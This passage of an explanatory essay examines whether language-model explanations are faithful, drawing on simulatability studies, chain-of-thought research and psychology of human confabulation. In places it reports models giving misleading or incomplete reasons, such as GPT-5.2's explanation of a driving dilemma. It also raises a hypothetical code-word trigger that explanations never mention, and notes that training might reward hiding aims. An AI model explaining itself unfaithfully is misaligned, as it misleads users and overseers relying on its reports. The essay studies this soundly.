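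Accuracy rose far less, by about 2 points, when the related questions had nothing to do with cues. Comparison with the observer without an explanation showed how much of this gain came from the chain. On two of the four sets of questions, the chain's advantage over seeing the answer alone grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. On the other two, accuracy rose only because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

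The skill transferred to new cues that favoured an answer, but much less to cues that argued against one. In one experiment, the score rose from 34% to 72% for favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% for unfavourable ones. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general questions. The models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

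### Equal scores for different processes

Of the two programs that sum the numbers from 1 to n, one adds repeatedly and the other multiplies and halves. If both came with the explanation "This program multiplies and halves", an observer who used it would predict every output of both programs correctly. The explanation would therefore have a precision of 1 for both, although it is false of the first.

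The same can happen with explanations that only list which facts mattered. In a set of medical records, every patient past menopause might be over 50 and all the others younger. A model that predicts cancer recurrence from age could then always give the same answers as one that predicts it from menopause. The explanation "I relied on the patient's age" would predict both models' answers equally well. To tell the models apart, a researcher would need a case such as a 35-year-old past menopause. Mayne and colleagues avoided medically inconsistent cases because they wanted realistic ones. That is sensible for predicting ordinary use, but it excludes some inputs that would distinguish two processes.

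### Leaks and chosen inputs

Earlier tests of simulatability often asked observers to predict the model's answer to the same question it had just explained. An explanation that ended "so the answer is yes" would score perfectly without giving any reasons. Asking observers about different questions prevents this. Showing both observers the original answer also ensures that an explanation gets no credit for repeating it.

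Leaks remain possible in the training experiments because each question had only two options. If a chain includes a statement that the cue changed the answer, it can be inferred that the model would otherwise have chosen the other option. This information is legitimate if the statement is true, but the simulator can use it without understanding how the model weighed the evidence.

The choice of questions can also keep an explanation's omissions from lowering its score. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but changed the prediction when those details changed. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, an observer might decide that the explanation doesn't settle a question about marital status, and the precision score would then exclude that question. Generality wouldn't reveal the omission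 either, because it measures only how varied the remaining questions are. Mayne and colleagues required a prediction for every case, so an omission could lower the score.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Simulatability is also open to the objection that tests of a model's outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests never compare an explanation with the internal computation. The parts of a network that produce its answers could share no weights with the parts that produce its explanations, and their outputs could still agree. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They say that their own measure, which compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, also tests only self-consistency.

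Other researchers still use behavioural tests. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses self-consistency checks to measure faithfulness, and says there is no reason to trust free-form explanations that such checks can't evaluate. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, accept that a text need not correspond to the model's computation. They argue that a behavioural substitute is still needed, because researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness and a complete account of the computation would be incomprehensible.

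Some explanations can be judged entirely by whether they predict behaviour. At the level of inputs and outputs, "I diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age" is a claim about how the diagnosis would vary with age and with other facts. If the explanation correctly predicts this across enough varied patients, it is faithful at that level, even if a separate part of the network wrote it. The patients must include cases that separate age from whatever usually accompanies it.

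Predicting behaviour isn't an adequate test of explanations that describe intermediate steps. The explanation "I carried the one" predicts every sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right, although the model doesn't add that way. Its mistakes could reveal the difference, but when a model makes few mistakes there is little to compare, so testing the explanation requires intervening inside the network.

An explanation can also be faithful when the model's behaviour is inconsistent. In one driving dilemma where either choice would kill five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but an observer could not have used it to predict the next choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the related problem that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the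 effect of this randomness by calculating the score of a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for explanations. Randomness therefore limits the score but accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Rare cases and further training

An average over many inputs can hide serious failures. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of 34% overall but −30% on the driving dilemmas, where they made predictions worse. In one of these dilemmas, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation. It let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

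In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count doesn't exclude cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

Rarer failures might not appear at all. Suppose a model behaves differently on one input in 10,000, perhaps because of a code word, and its explanations never mention this. A random sample of 7,000 inputs, the number of pairs in the study, has about an even chance of containing no such case. Even if one appears, it will hardly affect the average. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models on cases with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open how the results relate to settings where a model has one.

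Being able to predict a model's present behaviour is also little help in predicting how further training will change it. The model that relied on age and the one that relied on menopause gave identical answers to the original records. If a developer trained both on new records in which age and menopausal status often did not match, they could begin to disagree, and the developer could not tell which would change from an explanation that had predicted both equally well. Knowing which fact each network used would at least provide a starting point.

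Training also changes the explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The normalised gain stayed flat or fell in the early stages, then rose as the developers trained the model to act as an assistant. In the larger reasoning version, it reached 34.3% after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check.

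Han and colleagues found that the same kind of reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. They planted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought. To pass, the model had to change its position in response, either in its reasoning or in its answer, and explain any later change of mind. Across 12 models, 49.7% of outputs failed. In comparisons within model families, adding reinforcement learning could increase failures even when accuracy did not fall. These results are compatible with those for Olmo 3, because a model can become easier to predict from its explanations while its written steps become less coherent or have less influence on its answers.

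## How people give reasons for what they do

Psychologists compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses long before anyone tested language models this way. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked whether people who had just made a judgement knew more about what had influenced it than people who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that they usually did not, because both groups rely on general beliefs about why people do things.

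### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

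This looks like confabulation, a sincere but false account of the causes of one's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that "Why this?" usually means "Why this rather than that?" A fine knit is a good reason to prefer one pair of stockings to a coarser pair, but it can't explain a preference between identical pairs.

The denials about position are easier to defend. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people had followed a shopper's habit of not choosing until they had seen the later items. Ben Newell and David Shanks turned this into an objection in a 2014 critical review. People might inspect the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. Position would then affect only the order of the comparisons, and someone who denied choosing by position would be right about how they decided. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025)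 similarly objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that people could introspect only the process.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name something, such as a detergent. Learning pairs such as "ocean-moon" doubled the frequency of related answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". Such a reason could well be true, since the word pair may have worked only on people who already knew the brand. The figures also suggest that about half of the students who gave a related answer would have given it without learning the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

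People also reported influences that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact.

### Participants against observers

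The comparison with outsiders came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then reported how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who hadn't read a file, estimated how such details would affect someone's ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

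| Rating | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, at 0.98. Almost everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. For the other ratings, both groups held the same wrong beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

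That standard is sensible, but this experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation was calculated from only five details. Each woman also read just one version of the file, so she could not see what difference the coffee made, whereas the researchers could calculate it by comparing groups. Critics soon objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

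### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

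Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including swaps they reported noticing later. People given unlimited time and less similar faces noticed at most 27% of the swaps immediately. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

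The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some reasons fitted only the swapped-in face, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn, so some memory of that choice had survived even though the person hadn't noticed the swap.

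Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux had reported an even stranger case in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled most of his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to pick out related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half controlled. When they asked why, he answered using the left half, which had not seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

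Both experiments show that people can give a convincing reason without knowing the real one. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because in each case the right answer was unavailable. The surgery had cut off the information the patient needed, and the card trick left people explaining a choice they had never made. In the card experiment, people's explanations of these false choices closely resembled their explanations of real ones. That resemblance doesn't establish that confabulation is the norm even for real choices, a "radical reading" that Johansson and colleagues considered, because true and false reports can sound the same, as true and false memories often do.

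### Fast and slow thinking

In 1975, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found a similar gap between choices and reasons in a logic task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show B, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only a B paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are B and 7, but most people choose B and 3.

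If the rule is instead "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other", the right cards are B and 3, and most people choose them. People seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, but they explained their choices differently for each rule. For the second rule, they said they were trying to prove it false, which is the correct approach. For the first, the same people said they were trying to prove it true. Wason and Evans suggested that one process had picked the cards and another had justified the choice. In a later study, they gave people a solution and told them it was correct, and people confidently justified it even when it was wrong.

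This work helped start dual-process theory. In the version that Evans and Keith Stanovich defended in 2013, Type 1 processes run without working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they think. Type 2 processes need working memory and let people reason about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes are usually faster, but speed is not part of the definition. Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 processes may accept, justify or replace.

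In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but algebra gives the right answer, 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x = 0.05.

Critics doubt that thinking divides neatly into two types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features supposed to separate the types do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and often the same rules. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer first under time pressure while remembering something else, and then again after thinking. People whose second answer was right had often been right the first time. In those cases, deliberation confirmed the answer or helped to justify it, but did not produce it.

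If both kinds of process contribute to an answer, neither is the whole of the reasoning. If someone immediately thinks of 5 cents, checks it with algebra and then says "I worked it out with algebra", they are wrong about where the answer came from but right that they used algebra, and the check matters if it would have caught a mistake. An accurate account would be "It came to me, and then I checked". If the person first thinks of 10 cents and the algebra corrects it, the algebra did produce the answer. These are facts about what happened and in what order, and they don't depend on how many types of process psychologists distinguish. The case is ambiguous when intuition and algebra reach the answer independently and either would have been enough.

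### When people are right about themselves

In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they are currently attending to, and often what they attended to a moment ago. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head can say "4 times 6 is 24, carry the 2" as they go. They can't report how "4 times 6" brought 24 to mind, because that step involves no intermediate thoughts. Asking people why they did something encourages them to come up with a theory, and asking them to explain themselves as they go can change how they think.

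Thinking aloud, by contrast, seems to change little. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that it had practically no effect on how well people did a task, although it could slow them down. This suggests that speaking doesn't replace the process with another one, though it doesn't prove that the reports are complete.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report intermediate results, but they distinguished these from the process itself. They would call "carry the 2" an intermediate result. Their own example was a man who recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. Peter White complained in a 1988 review that nobody had made the distinction between process and content clear enough to test. The distinction seems to add little for mental arithmetic, because the intermediate results, in order, are the steps of the method as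 most people would describe it.

The best recent evidence for accurate self-reports is about everyday choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. In the standard model, which weighs up all the attributes,

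value of a home = w₁ × size + w₂ × kitchen quality + …

and the person chooses the home with the higher value. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and nothing else matters. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. One that scores 0.8 and 0.1 is worth 0.62, so this person takes the larger home with the bad kitchen.

For the average participant, the reported and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study where people chose films and then had to watch a trailer for one of them. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for earlier studies, so people in those studies already knew their own weights better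 than Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion suggests. Even so, when Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, their average guess was 0.44, well below the actual results.

They also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money the better they described how that person had chosen. They were still less accurate than the participants, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So people knew something about their choices that a motivated observer couldn't work out from the choices alone. That knowledge might come from past experience rather than introspection. For example, someone could already know that they hate small homes. The researchers doubt this because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they can't rule it out.

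Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as counting only which home was better on an attribute and ignoring by how much. Between 35% and 47% got all three right, compared with about 17% by chance. People seem to know what mattered to them better than they know how they turned it into a choice. The experiment didn't test lower-level processes, and Morris and colleagues doubt that people could report things like how the evidence for each option builds up in the brain.

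These results fit part of what Nisbett and Wilson believed. They expected people to be right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few tempting alternatives. University admissions officers should know roughly how they weigh grades, because they learned explicit rules for it. In the study of homes, participants had the attributes in a table in front of them, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. People do worse with influences that seem irrelevant, such as the order of the options, with things that didn't happen, such as someone not smiling, and with explanations given long afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that private knowledge, such as what someone was paying attention to, can sometimes make a person more accurate than an outsider. But they didn't expect this to be true in general, whereas participants in the studies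 of homes and films were clearly more accurate than observers on average.

### What reasons may be for

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. When a person flips a switch because they want light, their desire for light and their belief that the switch will turn it on together cause the action. A person can also have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. A manager who sacks an employee may know that she is often late and also dislike her. If only the dislike moved him, then "because she was late" is a false explanation, even though her lateness would have justified sacking her. Davidson did not think that the explanation also had to describe events in the brain or follow from a strict psychological law.

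On this account, a person in the stocking experiment who said "I chose this pair because it seemed the best" would be right if inspecting the pairs in order had created that impression and the impression led to the choice. The person would be wrong only about why the pair seemed best. "I chose her because she has dark hair" could not be true in this way if the person had chosen a blonde woman.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasons mainly serve to justify ourselves and persuade others. If so, we would expect people to be less critical of their own reasons than of other people's. Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments that supposedly came from others, one of which was their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected it, and they were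 more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong. Mercier and Sperber's theory explains why people offer reasons so readily, even when they don't know the cause. It doesn't imply that the reasons are usually false, since a justification that others can easily disprove is not much use.

Fiery Cushman suggested in "Rationalization is rational" (2020) that even an invented reason can be useful to the person who invents it. Habits, instincts and social norms often lead to sensible behaviour without any reasoning. People can work out which beliefs and desires would have made that behaviour rational, adopt them, and use them in later reasoning. For example, someone who has always followed a family custom of washing rice might decide that it removes dirt, and so start washing lentils too. They didn't originally wash rice for that reason, but adopting it may still improve later decisions. The benefit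 depends on the original behaviour having been sensible, and someone who rationalises a prejudice in the same way will only extend it.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a man tells his friends that he turned down a job to spend more time with his children, they can expect him to be home in the evenings and can object if he takes an even busier job. Knowing this gives him a reason to act consistently with what he told them. People who explain themselves therefore become more predictable partly because they later act in line with their explanations.

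Choice blindness offers some evidence that false reasons can shape later behaviour. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that after two faces were swapped, people tended to prefer the one they wrongly believed they had chosen. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of 140 people's answers to political questions. Those who accepted the new answers shifted towards them, and the shift remained a week later. It was considerably larger among people who also had to argue for the false answers. Cushman's and McGeer's theories can both explain this, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between adopting a belief and keeping a commitment.

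These theories are compatible. The man who turned down the job may be reporting a real desire, defending his decision and committing himself in one sentence. But only Davidson's account is mainly about whether the reason actually caused the action, which is also what faithfulness concerns. A reason can succeed as a justification, a useful fiction or a promise and still be unfaithful.

### Comparing people with language models

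In an appendix on whether written reasoning in language models resembles human reasoning, Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's experiments and the split-brain studies. They suggest that brains and transformers may both work in parallel but produce a sequential story. They call the analogy speculative and don't claim that models think like people. The safest lesson is that when a person or a model gives a fluent and plausible reason, those qualities are weak evidence that the reason is accurate. The experimental methods also apply to models, especially the comparison with an observer.

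It is tempting to conclude that if people confabulate, we shouldn't demand more of models. Barez and colleagues reject this for three reasons:

- In critical settings, other evidence such as official documents can be used to check what people say, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning unchecked.
- People don't normally receive training that separates their thoughts from their words, but a model's training can reward it for hiding its aims.
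- It would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will, but researchers may inspect a model's internal states.

The last reason is the strongest. Documents can confirm that an employee was late, but not that the manager fired her for it. People also learn from childhood which reasons others will accept, so their training differs from a neural network's partly in degree, though a developer can reward particular wording far more directly than any parent could.

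A more basic difference is that people share bodies, needs and much of their culture with their listeners. Nisbett and Wilson imagine someone explaining that they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. This explanation might only be a general theory about parties, but it has a good chance of being true because the theory is about people and the speaker is a person. Language models have learned the same theories from human writing, but there is less reason to expect the theories to be true of them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would have been a good guess about how a person adds.

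Listeners make the problem worse because, as Jacovi and Goldberg explain, people readily see intentions in whatever they observe, including the animated shapes in a well-known 1944 experiment. If translation software keeps making "doctor" masculine, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution and argue that an explanation has to match it as well as the causal facts. For example, when a model highlights words in a review, one reader may think it based its decision on those words alone, while another thinks it decided first and then picked out evidence. Developers can't control which interpretation readers choose, but they can build the system so that a particular one is true. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a model that decides from the full text, selects some words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same decision.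 The highlighted words are then evidence for the decision, though they may not be what led to it.

They also warn against making persuasion a goal. People explain themselves for many purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and a listener may not share the speaker's purpose. Someone using a model usually wants to understand its decision, especially if the decision is wrong. If Mercier and Sperber are right about people, copying human explanations would teach a model a practice that developed largely for purposes other than helping someone understand a decision.

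McGeer's account applies least well to neural networks. Her kind of commitment requires someone who remembers what they said and has to answer for it later. A model's explanation can influence the rest of a conversation because it becomes part of the model's input, but it doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation normally starts without it. A system that stores its past explanations could be made to consult them, and developers can train a model to behave as its explanations predict. But then the developer is mainly the one keeping the commitment, and the one others can hold responsible if the model's behavior doesn't match it.

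In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a close counterpart of one of the human experiments on language models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats according to five random weights for attributes such as ceiling height. The training data didn't include the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute on a character's behalf. The models' reports had a correlation of 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights that fitted their own choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about such choices doesn't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and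 0.75.

The models may have learned something like "Macbeth prefers low ceilings" and used it both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection. A person who knows that they like large homes could use that knowledge in much the same way. Either report can be faithful to the preferences behind the choice, as Davidson's account requires, without describing how the person or model compares two options.

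Direct access to a network also removes a limitation of the experiments on people. Nobody in the job applicant study could read the file for the first time both with and without the spilled coffee, so the researchers had to compare groups. With a network, researchers can run the same weights on both versions and see whether the coffee changed the rating. They can then patch internal values from one run into the other to find which ones carried the effect. If the model's explanation for a lower rating is that the applicant seemed clumsy, researchers can test whether the rating depended on the coffee and whether anything in the network that represents clumsiness was involved.
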